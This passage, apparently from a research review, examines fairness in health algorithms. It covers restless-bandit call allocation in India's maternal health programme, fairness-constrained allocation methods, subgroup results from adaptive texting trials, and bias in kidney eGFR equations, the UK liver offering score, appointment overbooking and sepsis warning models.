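The closest thing to evidence on benefit comes from an earlier trial with 60,464 women. In *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions*, Dasgupta, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) surveyed only women at "high risk", meaning they had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. About half of all participants meet at least one of these conditions. Among those who answered the survey, calls increased listening by about 7 seconds per message over the next 12 messages. This gain was statistically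 significant, but the women's health knowledge did not improve significantly. The calls therefore seem to have increased listening among disadvantaged women, but the study didn't compare them with better-off women, so it can't show whether one group benefited more.

The check does not cover caste or religion because ARMMAN deliberately does not collect them. Under Indian government principles for responsible AI, systems must not discriminate on either ground. Not collecting this data protects the women's privacy, but language, income and education may still act as proxies for caste and religion. Nobody can tell from SAHELI's records whether one caste gets fewer calls than another.

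SAHELI also removed some women before the ranking began. Anyone who had listened to no automated message for six weeks was ineligible, since many such cases turned out to be wrong numbers or women who were not pregnant. This rule saves calls, but a woman whose husband keeps the phone can look the same in the data as a wrong number. Rules like this may exclude many women. In the 2025 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, which required women to have answered a message in the previous four weeks, removing inactive women left 19,970 of the 34,453 who had registered. Of the 4,495 women the algorithm then selected for a call, 3,469 answered.

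The fairness check used all enrolled women as its baseline, so its figures already include the effect of these exclusions on each education group. But the figures could still leave out a gap *within* a group, for instance if poor women with their own phones got most of the calls and those without got hardly any. ARMMAN could check this because the programme records who owns the phone.

The team removed from the training data any clusters whose listening changed by more than 20% within a week, because network outages had caused such changes. If outages are more common in poorer areas, the model will have learned less about the women who live there.

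Later evidence adds little on fairness. *Scalable Decision-Focused Learning in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) reports that ARMMAN staff examined the mothers selected in a simulation and found no specific bias. It also notes that every woman keeps getting the messages and can request a call for free. In the pilot, however, women requested less than a tenth as many calls as the programme initiated. The 2026 review by Verma and colleagues gives its trial results for all women together, with no breakdown by education or income.

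### Why maximising the total can starve a group

Suppose that A and C in the example of the three women each stand for a group of 1,000 women, and that there are 100 calls a week. If women can get repeat calls, group A may get all the calls every week. SAHELI's 12-week wait prevents this, because women drop out of the ranking after their call. But new women keep enrolling, and if enough of them resemble A, group C may never get a call.

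Herlihy, Prins and colleagues (2021) report in *Planning to Fairly Allocate* that policies based on the Whittle index tend to give all the help to a small number of people, even when everyone would benefit. The people left out would benefit slightly less than those who get it.

Unequal information can have the same effect when the groups' needs are identical. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) warns that an algorithm may give almost everything to the group whose highest-risk members are easier to recognise. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 women, a call would add 1.0 weeks of listening for 200 women and 0.2 weeks for the other 800. The algorithm can identify the 200 women in the first group but not in the second, so it gives everyone in the second group the average score of 0.36. If there are 200 calls, they all go to the first group, although 200 women in the second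 would benefit just as much.

### A guaranteed minimum chance

Researchers have proposed several remedies, but the evidence for them comes from simulations and recorded data, not from trials in running programmes.

Herlihy and colleagues guarantee each person a minimum chance of selection. Their method gives person i a fixed probability pᵢ of being picked in each round and chooses these probabilities to

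maximise Σ fᵢ(pᵢ), with ℓ ≤ pᵢ ≤ u and Σ pᵢ ≤ k

where k is the number of calls, ℓ is the guaranteed minimum and u is an upper limit. The function fᵢ gives the share of time that person i spends in the good state:

f = r / (1 − s + r)

As before, r is the chance of returning and s the chance of staying, but each is now averaged over rounds with and without a call. With no calls, the formula gives the 33%, 71% and 17% in the table. A lottery then draws people with these probabilities without exceeding the budget.

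Even with a guaranteed minimum chance of a call each week, a woman can easily go months without one. Suppose 20,000 women share 1,000 calls a week. A minimum of 1% a week commits 200 of the calls, but a woman who has only the minimum chance still has a 77% probability of getting no call in six months. Giving her a 50% chance of at least one call in that time would require a minimum of about 2.6%, which commits more than half the calls.

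The probabilities also ignore a person's current state, so a woman who stopped listening yesterday is no more likely to get a call than she was last week. SAHELI's pilot used people's current state to direct all the first week's calls. Herlihy and colleagues tested the method in simulations, some based on patients who use a breathing device for sleep apnoea, and found that it kept most of the total benefit. They also looked for a way to modify the Whittle index so that everyone gets help within a set period, but concluded that the index could then no longer score each person separately, which is its main advantage.

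They chose to equalise chances because a planner controls who gets help but controls only indirectly how people fare. Li and Varakantham (2022), in *Efficient resource allocation with fairness constraints in restless multi-armed bandits*, also add fairness constraints to the selection. Killian, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, object that such rules can send help to people who do well without it while outcomes remain unequal.

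### Balancing the outcomes of groups

Killian and colleagues instead divide the calls into a separate budget for each group and use the Whittle index only within groups. If V_g(b) is the total outcome group g can expect from b calls per round, and B is the number of calls available, there are two ways to set the budgets:

- Maximin: maximise the smallest V_g(b_g), with Σ b_g = B. The algorithm hands out the calls one by one, each time to the group with the worst expected outcome so far.
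- Nash welfare: maximise the product of all the V_g(b_g), with Σ b_g = B. Each call goes to the group whose outcome would rise by the largest *proportion*.

Their small example has two calls and two groups, with V₁ = 2b + 1 and V₂ = 4(b + 1).

| Aim | Calls to group 1 | Calls to group 2 | Outcome of group 1 | Outcome of group 2 | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
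| Nash welfare | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 24 |
| Maximin | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 20 |

Maximin can keep sending calls to the worst-off group even when those calls barely help, while other groups miss out on calls that would have worked. Nash welfare avoids this problem because calls to a group that hardly responds produce only a tiny proportional gain.

Nash welfare favours small groups. Ten calls can greatly improve the total for a group of 20 people, but they hardly change it for a group of 200. The researchers correct for this by simulating extra members until all groups are the same size, setting the budgets, and then scaling the budgets back to the real group sizes. This correction relies on a conjecture that held in their experiments but that they did not prove. Maximin only requires dividing each group's outcome by its size.

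In a simulation modelled on a maternal health programme, the two methods made group outcomes two to four times as equal as the ordinary Whittle policy did, as measured by the Gini index, which is 0 when all groups have the same average outcome. They reduced the total benefit by at most 15%.

### A simulated diabetes programme

*New Approach to Equitable Intervention Planning to Improve Engagement and Outcomes* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to a more detailed model of a programme for type 2 diabetes. Each simulated patient is engaged, only using the app, or permanently out of the programme. Each also has a long-term blood sugar level (HbA1c) above or below 8%. Patients who respond when the care team contacts them have a better chance of reaching the healthy range three months later. The patients fall into six groups by age and sex.

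With 300 patients and 30 contacts a month, maximin made outcomes across the groups almost four times as equal as the ordinary Whittle policy did, and the total outcome was only slightly lower. Across all settings, the fair policies reduced the average difference between groups by up to 85%.

The team also calculated how much staff time the fairer policies would need. To get 200 of the 300 patients into the healthy range, the ordinary Whittle policy and Nash welfare each needed about 30 contacts a month, while maximin needed about 45. Simple rules like those in current use, which contact patients with high blood sugar at random or in turn, needed up to 100. When the researchers changed one group so that contacts barely helped it, maximin gave that group too many contacts and the others did worse, while Nash welfare kept the total about as high as the ordinary policy did.

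These results depend heavily on assumed group differences. The team took blood sugar changes from insurance claims and dropout rates from a diabetes prevention programme that mostly meets in person. But it had no public data on how well contacts work in each group, so it assumed that responding to a contact raises the chance of reaching healthy blood sugar by 25% in the youngest patients, 50% in the middle group and 75% in the oldest. The simulation therefore shows that the methods can narrow such gaps, but not how large the gaps are in a real programme. Killian and colleagues call the numbers "merely illustrative" and want trials in real programmes.

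### Matching the population mix

A designer can also penalise the algorithm when the people it selects differ from the population. Singh, Tambe and Taneja, in *Towards Fairness Constrained Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. If q_g is a group's share of the calls and p_g is its share of the population, the usual formula is

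D = Σ q_g × ln(q_g / p_g)

D is zero when the shares match. The algorithm maximises total reward minus a multiple of D. Initial results on recorded data suggested that this could improve fairness without making the solution worse.

The penalty could work against ARMMAN's aims if it were applied to SAHELI. Women without schooling were 2.8% of those enrolled and 5.5% of those selected, which gives D = 0.0105. If they had been only 1% of those selected, D would have been 0.0079, so the penalty would be smaller for under-representing these women than for over-representing them. Swapping p and q in the formula would make under-representation the more heavily penalised of the two, but over-representation would still be penalised. A team that wants to give priority to the worst off should compare the calls with a target mix it has chosen, rather than with the mix of people who enrolled.

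*Outcome-Fair Restless Multi-Armed Bandits for Stochastic Deadline Scheduling* (Sharma and Meshram, 2026) sets a target for results instead of selection. Its method adjusts the Whittle index over time so that each group reaches a guaranteed long-run rate of completed jobs. In numerical examples about scheduling jobs on servers, not health calls, fairness reduced profit, but by less when there was more capacity. If the same holds for health calls, fairness will reduce the overall benefit most in the programmes with the fewest staff.

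### When the probabilities are wrong

Many of these methods assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. Sood, Jain and Gujar point out that this assumption limits the methods' use in practice, where the probabilities are largely unknown. With errors as large as SAHELI's, a maximin planner could easily misjudge which group is worst off.

In *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits*, Verma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) therefore learn the probabilities and group budgets together. On synthetic data and large real-world datasets, this made the allocation much more equal with little loss in total benefit.

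A minimum chance of selection can help here too because it keeps supplying data on every group, as the limits on the probabilities in MiWaves do.

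## What trials of adaptive interventions report for different groups

A simulation can show that a fairness rule narrows a gap among simulated patients, but a randomised trial with results for each group is needed to show whether an adaptive programme helps real people and whether it helps some more than others.

The four example trials are DIAMANTE on walking, StayWell on depression, REINFORCE on taking medication, and the trial with veterans in pain. Only DIAMANTE and StayWell had a comparison group that got the same kinds of messages at random. Without such a group, a trial can't separate the benefit of adapting the messages from the benefit of getting messages at all.

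### Whether adaptation helped on average

In the DIAMANTE trial, a Thompson sampling algorithm chose daily texts encouraging people with diabetes and symptoms of depression to walk more. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, 2024) reports results for 168 adults, 40 of whom preferred Spanish to English. The team had planned for 276, but the pandemic interrupted recruitment. Over 24 weeks, daily steps rose by an estimated 606 (19%) in the adaptive group, 59 (1.6%) in the group with random texts and 136 (3.9%) in a control group that got only a weekly question about mood. The adaptive group's steps increased significantly faster than either other group's.

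This is the best evidence that adaptation itself can help, but it is weaker than one would expect from the p-values (0.001 or lower). The adaptive group started lower, at about 3,200 steps a day compared with 3,700 in the random group, and both ended at about 3,800. If some of that low start was temporary, part of the rise would have happened anyway. The statistical model also allowed each person a different starting level but not a different trend. If people's trends typically differed by 10 steps a day, or about 1,700 steps over the whole trial, the difference between the two groups' trends, 3.3 steps a day, would have a standard error of about 2 and would not be significant. The adaptive group also went without a motivational message on only 9% of days, compared with 24% for the random group, so it may have walked more because it got more messages.

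The StayWell trial was much larger, and its result was less encouraging. It enrolled 1,121 US adults in a 60-day texting programme (Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues, 2025, *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*). In the adaptive group, an algorithm chose the type and timing of tips drawn from talking therapies to try to raise each person's daily mood rating. The random group got the same tips, selected at random, and the control group got only the daily question about mood.

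Depression scores fell by 25% overall, from 11.1 to 8.3 on a scale from 0 to 24. They fell by 3.1 points in the adaptive group, 2.5 in the random group and 2.7 in the control group, but chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.23). The differences in anxiety were just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053). Because everyone got at least the mood question, the trial can't show how much of the overall improvement would have happened without the programme.

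The algorithm may have adapted very little. It learned only from each person's own replies, so it had at most 60 ratings per person to cover six kinds of tip, the option of sending none, and three times of day. People in both groups got each of the seven options about eight times on average, with a range of 1 to 18 times in each group. The algorithm could still have matched tips to particular days, and Arévalo Avalos and colleagues see more variety in the adaptive group, but they accept that the personalisation may have been insufficient.

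### StayWell's coding error

Because of a coding error, 97 people in StayWell's adaptive group did not get the messages the algorithm was supposed to choose. The team understandably removed their data, but removing people after randomisation can make the groups less alike, especially if the error affected people who joined at a particular time or through a particular advertisement.

After the removals, 32% of the adaptive group found it very hard to pay for basic needs, compared with 23% of the random group. Asian or Pacific Islander people made up 4% of the adaptive group and 10% of the random group. Randomisation alone would seldom produce differences this large. The paper doesn't connect the differences with the error or describe the 97 people removed, so it is unclear whether the removals caused the differences.

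According to *A Text Messaging Intervention (StayWell at Home) to Counteract Depression and Anxiety*, a different coding error in an earlier round of the programme meant that everyone got random messages, so the team could not test its algorithm. Anyone comparing how an algorithm treats different groups should first check that participants received what it selected.

### Poorer patients in DIAMANTE

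DIAMANTE has the most encouraging result for a disadvantaged group. The team recruited 63 of the 168 participants from public clinics in San Francisco and the rest online. The clinic patients mostly had Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and were more likely than the online participants to speak Spanish or have little formal education.

In the adaptive group, daily steps rose by 31% among clinic patients and by 12% among people recruited online. The adaptive group did significantly better than the other two groups only among clinic patients. If this pattern is real, the clinic patients, who were poorer, benefited more. The pattern is more credible than most subgroup results because the team planned the comparison in advance.

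However, the split is by recruitment source, which is only a rough stand-in for income or language. The two samples joined at partly different stages of the pandemic, and clinic patients could get help in person. Aguilera suggests that clinic patients may have gained more because they had less access to such programmes, because the programme was better integrated into their care, or because similar people had helped design it. Each group had only about 21 clinic patients.

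Aguilera reports no separate results by language or income. The team balanced the groups by language, but 13 Spanish speakers got adaptive messages and 12 got random ones, so a comparison would have been very imprecise. The algorithm used age and gender to choose messages, but the published message counts are for the whole adaptive group, so they don't show whether men and women got different texts.

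### When the benefit goes to people who are less ill

After finding no overall difference in StayWell, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues looked separately at people with milder and more severe symptoms. Among the 403 people who started with depression scores below 10, the adaptive group improved by 1.2 points more than the random group (p = 0.028). Among the 546 with higher scores, the three groups did not differ significantly.

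*The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern from the REINFORCE trial, in which 60 people with diabetes used electronic pill bottles that recorded when they were opened. Half also got daily texts chosen by an algorithm, and the other half got none. After adjustment for differences at the start, adherence (how consistently people took their medication) was 13.6 percentage points higher with the texts. Among the 34 people whose blood sugar was closer to normal, it was 33.6 points higher (36.6 in the abstract). Among the 26 with poorer control, there was no significant difference.

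If these patterns are real, the people with the greatest need gain the least from the algorithm. In StayWell, the milder group averaged 5.6 points at the start and the more severe group 15.2, so an extra improvement of 1.2 points for the milder group alone would widen the gap between them. Aguilera notes that diabetes and depression both show racial and socioeconomic disparities, so a benefit limited to milder cases would probably also favour better-off people.

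Accepting such a gap could be reasonable, because cheap texts might stop mild depression from getting worse and leave therapists more time for severely ill people. But this reasoning holds only if therapists are available and the service doesn't offer severely ill people texts instead of therapy.

It is too early to conclude that adaptation favours healthier people. Arévalo Avalos and colleagues compared the three groups at two levels of depression and two levels of anxiety, and found one significant result. That result is exploratory, meaning the researchers came across it after seeing the main results and had not committed to the comparison beforehand. If the algorithm made no difference to anyone, four independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time.

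A significant result in one subgroup and none in another also doesn't show that the subgroups differ. StayWell's overall figures imply that people with more severe symptoms improved by roughly 0.2 points more with the algorithm than with random tips. The estimates for the two subgroups, 1.2 and 0.2, each have a standard error of about half a point, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The algorithm's choices also looked so close to random that it would be odd if they helped one subgroup substantially.

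REINFORCE directly tested the difference between subgroups, and the result was strong (p = 0.001). But Lauffenburger and colleagues describe their subgroup analyses as hypothesis-generating, and the numbers are implausibly extreme. If 34 people gained an average of 33.6 points and the overall average gain was 13.6, the other 26 must have lost about 13 points on average, though this arithmetic is only approximate because the subgroup models were separate. Either the texts did some harm, which would be an important unintended effect, or a few unusual patients distorted the estimates.

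### Women in the pain trial

The pain trial included 278 veterans, according to its abstract, which Neuroscience News reprints. On average, the adaptive programme did at least about as well as standard phone therapy of ten 45-minute sessions, and it used less than half the therapist time. At three months, the adaptive group's disability scores were 0.7 points better on a 24-point scale.

In the adaptive group, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the standard group. Short or automated sessions are easier to fit into a working week, and the higher completion rate may explain part of the benefit. Choosing among the same three types of session at random might have kept patients in treatment equally well. The trial had no group treated that way, so the result supports the programme as a whole but doesn't show how much the algorithm contributed.

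The abstract gives no results for women. Only 30 of the 278 patients were women, with about 21 in the adaptive group and about nine in standard therapy. If women had the same rates of meaningful improvement in disability at six months as the whole trial (37% with the adaptive programme and 19% with standard therapy), the difference of 18 percentage points would have had a standard error of about 17. The results for women alone would therefore have been compatible with the programme helping them greatly or making them worse off.

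Piette and colleagues gave priority to other comparisons when designing the trial. They planned to balance the groups by site and age, and to compare early with later enrollees to see whether results improved as the algorithm learned. This comparison is sensible for an adaptive programme and also bears on fairness, because those who join first get the algorithm when it has had the least data to learn from.

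Gajane and colleagues later used the trial's data to simulate how the choice of features could affect men and women, but a simulation can't replace a comparison of women's actual outcomes. Trials can recruit more women. According to ReachMD, a 2026 trial of pain therapy included 764 people at nine veterans' health systems, and 39% of them, about 300, were women. Human coaches gave the feedback in that trial, so its results aren't evidence about algorithms, but an adaptive programme could presumably recruit from the same population.

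### People missing from the results

Even a complete table of results by group would leave out some of the people an algorithm might have worked badly for. In StayWell, 54 people texted "stop", on average after 17 days, and the team excluded them from the analysis. Of the 1,121 who remained, 172 supplied no scores at the end.

DIAMANTE required at least 28 days of step data. Of the 195 people recruited, 13 never installed the app or deleted it immediately, and the team excluded another 14 because their data were insufficient or incorrect. The app always had to stay open in the background, so people with old phones or little storage may have been more likely to be missing from the results. The main analysis does not show whether this happened.

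As in the night-worker example, the people who stay in a trial may be those who mind the messages least. REINFORCE avoided this problem by including all 60 participants in its main analysis, even the four who did not complete follow-up.

### Why silence about groups is not reassurance

The table shows how many people from some smaller groups these trials enrolled. For DIAMANTE and StayWell, the comparison group is the one that received random messages.

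| Trial | Group | Adaptive programme | Comparison group | Results for this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMANTE | Spanish speakers | 13 | 12 | None |
| StayWell | Latinx participants | 27 | 18 | None |
| StayWell | Men | 78 | 53 | None |
| Pain trial | Women | about 21 | about 9 | None in the abstract |
| REINFORCE | Women | 12 | 14 | Exploratory |
| REINFORCE | Non-white patients | 12 | 13 | Exploratory |

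REINFORCE, the smallest trial, reported the most about groups. White patients responded better than non-white patients to most kinds of message. Women responded better than men to messages about their own record of taking medication, but worse to the other kinds. These results come from 5,143 messages to 29 people, and the analysis did not account for each person receiving many messages. The results are useful for deciding what to test next but are too weak to justify sending different messages to women or to non-white patients.

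StayWell had more participants and a reason to compare groups, because symptoms in an earlier round of the programme had fallen more among Latinx users than among non-Latinx white users. The 2025 paper lists participants by gender, ethnicity, education and difficulty paying for basic needs, but it breaks down outcomes only by symptom severity. *Personalizing digital mental health*, which analyses data from the same trial, covers only the group that received random messages, so it can't show whom the algorithm helped.

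Published reviews suggest that the trial evidence is thin. Gajane and colleagues cite a 2019 review that found only three randomised trials of machine learning in digital health programmes and rated two of them "weak" overall. A 2023 review found 627 trials of AI in health care, of which 152 included patient-reported outcomes. These figures don't show how many trials reported results by group.

An average can hide a large difference. In StayWell, people in the adaptive group improved by 0.64 points more than those in the random group. The average would have been the same if white participants, who made up two thirds of the sample, had gained 1.2 points from the algorithm and everyone else had lost 0.5. (This split is invented, but nothing in the published averages rules it out.)

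*Impact of an SMS intervention to support type 2 diabetes self-management* (2025) reports such a difference in a text-message trial that did not test a learning algorithm. The messages improved self-reported medication adherence in men (odds ratio 1.89) but not in women (odds ratio 0.90). If half the men without messages took their medication as prescribed, an odds ratio of 1.89 would mean that about 65% of the men with messages did. The difference between the sexes was significant (p = 0.022), but it was the only significant subgroup difference for any of the trial's outcomes, so it too could be a chance finding.

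When a trial report doesn't mention a group, the researchers may not have looked, or they may have looked and found nothing worth reporting. In a small trial, finding nothing is hardly more reassuring than not looking. With about a dozen people on each side, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit or harm only if it is larger than a full standard deviation. StayWell's average advantage over random messages was about an eighth of a standard deviation. In most of the groups in the table, a trial would therefore miss nearly all the gaps that a health service might reasonably worry about.

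Researchers can still make small groups' data useful by publishing every group's estimate with its margin of error, even when the estimate is not statistically significant. Reviewers could then combine the results for Spanish speakers or for women across several trials. The combined estimates will exaggerate the gaps between groups if researchers publish only the striking results. Without any published group results, nobody can tell whether there is a gap.

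## Bias found in hospital, insurer and public health algorithms

Trials of adaptive programmes are too small to show how most groups fare. Transplant networks, hospitals and insurers have applied other algorithms, almost all of them fixed, to far more people, so researchers can often count who gained and who lost. The best-known case is the cost-based care-management score, which had a hidden bias in its proxy target. Outsiders have also found one algorithm with a openly biased formula and another whose bias came from the aim its designers chose. At least one audit found hardly any bias.

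### A race term in kidney equations

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An equation converts the creatinine level into an estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the amount of blood the kidneys filter each minute. Until 2021, US laboratory reports typically gave two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. The equations raised the estimate for Black patients because some studies had found higher creatinine levels in their blood. The multiplier was 1.159 in one common equation and 1.210 in another, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access, With Pranav Garimella* (2026).

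Adults on the US transplant list start to collect waiting time when their eGFR is 20 or lower, or when they begin regular dialysis. If a Black patient's eGFR would be 18 without the multiplier, multiplying by 1.159 raises it to 20.9. A white patient with the same kidney function would already be collecting time, but the Black patient collects none until the unadjusted figure drops to 17.3.

In response, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for the list, banned the use of equations with a race term for OPTN purposes in July 2022. In January 2023 it gave transplant programmes a year to search their lists for Black candidates who had lost waiting time and claim it back for them. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) sets out this timeline.

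In *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, Li (2024) compared the two years before the ban with the two years after it. The share of Black candidates who joined the waiting list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Black patients' share of all kidney transplants rose from 28.4% to 30.2%. Li also reports each group's death rate on the list and, for one year before the ban and one year after, its chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of joining.

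| Group | Transplant within a year, before | Transplant within a year, after | Deaths per 100 patient-years, before | Deaths per 100 patient-years, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | 5.14 | 4.27 |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | 6.35 | 5.17 |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | 5.81 | 4.14 |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | 5.01 | 4.47 |

Deaths fell in every group, so Li does not attribute the fall among Black candidates to the policy. The chance of a transplant rose by 3.2 percentage points for Black candidates and only 1.2 for white candidates. The new rules could explain that difference, but something else was clearly changing at the same time, because the chance rose just as much for Asian candidates as for Black candidates, even though Asian candidates' estimates never included the race term.

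There is better evidence on the second step, the return of lost time. HCPLive summarises a study by Khazanchi, Fleishman and colleagues that covered 181,314 people on the list, 56,344 of them Black. Programmes had restored lost time to 21,119 candidates, with a median of 1.7 years each. The researchers compared the trend in transplants before and after the policy began. The rate among Black candidates jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), while the rate among all other candidates did not change significantly. Afterwards both rates fell by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, and because the decline was the same in both groups, it probably had little to do with the policy.

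Local changes seem to have helped too. After health systems around Philadelphia switched to a race-free equation, 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*.

The remedy missed some of the people it was meant for because programmes needed old laboratory results to prove that a candidate had lost time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* looked at 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Only 109 got time back, and 104 did not have the required records. People who were already close to dialysis when they first saw a kidney specialist are probably the least likely to have such records, so the remedy may have missed many of the people whom late referral had hurt most. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* reports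 that some transplant centres used the policy more consistently than others.

Tighter OPTN rules took effect on 10 September 2025, according to its notice *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025). Programmes must now have written procedures for confirming a candidate's race and for searching old records, and they must tell candidates what they found.

Dropping the race term may also cause harm. AJMC's *New eGFR formula may inappropriately label Black potential kidney donors* describes research on past donors suggesting that the new equation could wrongly classify some healthy Black people as having chronic kidney disease. If hospitals turned them away as donors, some patients would miss out on a kidney from a relative. The switch was also still incomplete in June 2026, when the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were calling for a nationwide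 move to race-free estimates in decisions about medicines.

Black patients have sued the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the non-profit that managed the national list. UNOS replies that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated the scores, as Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed* reports. The courts have reached different results:

- In March 2024 a California federal court let most of one patient's discrimination claims against UNOS and the hospital Cedars-Sinai proceed (Midpage's *Anthony Randall v. United Network for Organ Sharing* (2024) summarises the ruling). In February 2026 a judge was considering whether to allow a class action against the two, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).
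- In Georgia, a federal judge allowed a Black veteran's civil rights claim to go ahead, as Caulder (2026), in *Organ Donor Network Must Face Veteran's Waitlist Bias Suit*, reports.
- In a third case, UNOS won on the federal civil rights claim because the court regarded its government money as payment for services, and the law in question covers only recipients of federal assistance. Midpage's *Welch v. United Network for Organ Sharing* gives the reasoning.

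None of these rulings settles whether UNOS discriminated against anyone.

### The UK liver score and younger patients

About half of the livers from deceased donors in the UK go through the National Liver Offering Scheme, which the public body NHS Blood and Transplant introduced in 2018. For each liver, a formula predicts how long every waiting patient would survive over the next five years with and without the transplant. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. According to the patient charity British Liver Trust, the health service also considered treating the sickest first or choosing whoever would live longest with the new liver, and benefit was meant to balance these two aims.

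The liver transplant formula uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*. The patient facts explicitly include age, as the kidney equations included race.

The scheme did well by its own standard. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* reports that in the first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not suffer. Death rates on the list also became more equal across ages, because the algorithm gave more livers to older patients and fewer to younger ones.

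Researchers later ran the formula on data from patients at Scotland's liver transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over were as ill as patients aged 25 to 49 by the standard measures of liver disease, but the two groups' median scores were very different.

| | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
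| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

In the second row, both groups are near the five-year maximum of 1,826 days. A 30-year-old who might live another 40 years with a new liver is credited with at most five, the same as a 65-year-old. The calculated benefit therefore depends almost entirely on predicted survival *without* a transplant, and the waiting-list data behind those predictions have short follow-up and may be biased. Survival capped at five years is convenient for statisticians, but it is a proxy for the life a transplant adds, and it undercounts the years gained by younger patients.

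One reasonable defence of the ranking is that someone with 861 days left can wait for another liver, while someone with 263 days left may not get a second chance. This defence holds only if the younger patient later gets an offer, but new older patients with higher scores keep joining the list.

In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups asked for the age problem to be addressed. They noted that the operator had already adjusted the algorithm once, after monitoring revealed an unintended consequence for liver cancer patients, and asked whether the change had worked. A separate statement, PSC Support's *NLOS*, argues that people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts, also wait longer than they should.

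NHS Blood and Transplant has kept the scheme under formal review. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its *NLOS 90 month monitoring report*. Its *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that the review committee has since finished its work and handed over to a team that will implement the changes. In late 2025 the organisation's statisticians were still helping to evaluate and carry out whatever the review required (NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from SCR* (2025)). Younger patients will benefit only once a new formula is in use, and only if it treats them differently.

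### Overbooking and missed appointments

Some clinics predict which patients will miss an appointment and book two people into one slot when a no-show seems likely. Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2019) explain in *Overbooked and Overlooked* that a clinic performs best if it puts the patients with the highest predicted no-show risk into the overbooked slots or the slots right after them.

Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of missing an appointment. If they are booked into the same slot, both will come 36% of the time. If each had only a 10% chance of missing it, both would come 81% of the time, so the software double-books the first pair before the second. Suppose one patient in the first pair never misses an appointment, but the model still predicts a 40% chance that they will. There is a 60% chance that the other patient also comes, in which case one of them will have to wait.

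Black patients can wait 30% longer than other patients, according to INFORMS's *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021). The research began with a large specialty clinic whose Black patients were more likely to miss appointments. A long wait might also make someone less willing to come next time, in which case predicting a missed appointment would help cause one, though this is a guess.

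In *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling*, Samorani and colleagues added a second objective to the scheduling software, to minimise the racial gap in waiting time. In tests on simulated and real data, the gap disappeared with no significant increase in scheduling cost. The schedules were tested only on a computer, so their effect on patients' actual waits won't be known until clinics use them.

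### Warnings of sepsis and deterioration

Hospitals also use models that warn staff when a patient may soon get much worse. Epic, whose patient record software had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024, supplies its customers with several, including one for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. According to TechTarget, they wrote that nobody had systematically evaluated how the tools perform in practice, especially in diverse populations.

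The sepsis model could serve some groups worse by warning doctors later about patients in those groups. An evaluation of 77,000 adults in Michigan hospitals found that the model may partly reflect doctors' own suspicions, since some of its data comes from treatment that doctors order once they already suspect sepsis (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). If doctors recognise sepsis later in one group, warnings for that group will probably come later too. The evaluation did not establish that this happens.

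The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model may therefore work less well at a hospital in a poor area with sicker patients than at one in a rich area. An auditor who compared groups only within each hospital could find no gap at either and miss the difference between them.

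The most reassuring audit is of a different early-warning model. Colacci, Pou-Prom and colleagues (2025) checked the model's predictions, what staff did and what happened to patients after a hospital had put it into use. *Equity signals from a deployed early warning model* reports that the model's sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flagged, was equitable across groups. Staff also became notably better at recording one underserved group's wishes about their care, so the tool may have helped to close a gap.

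The audit detected no differences between groups in deaths or transfers to intensive care, but this is weaker evidence because these events are uncommon, so small groups have few of them. Equal sensitivity also doesn't rule out more false alarms in one group. Still, an audit that follows a model from its predictions to patients' outcomes is much more informative than one that only measures accuracy.

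### Insurers' predictions of how long care is needed

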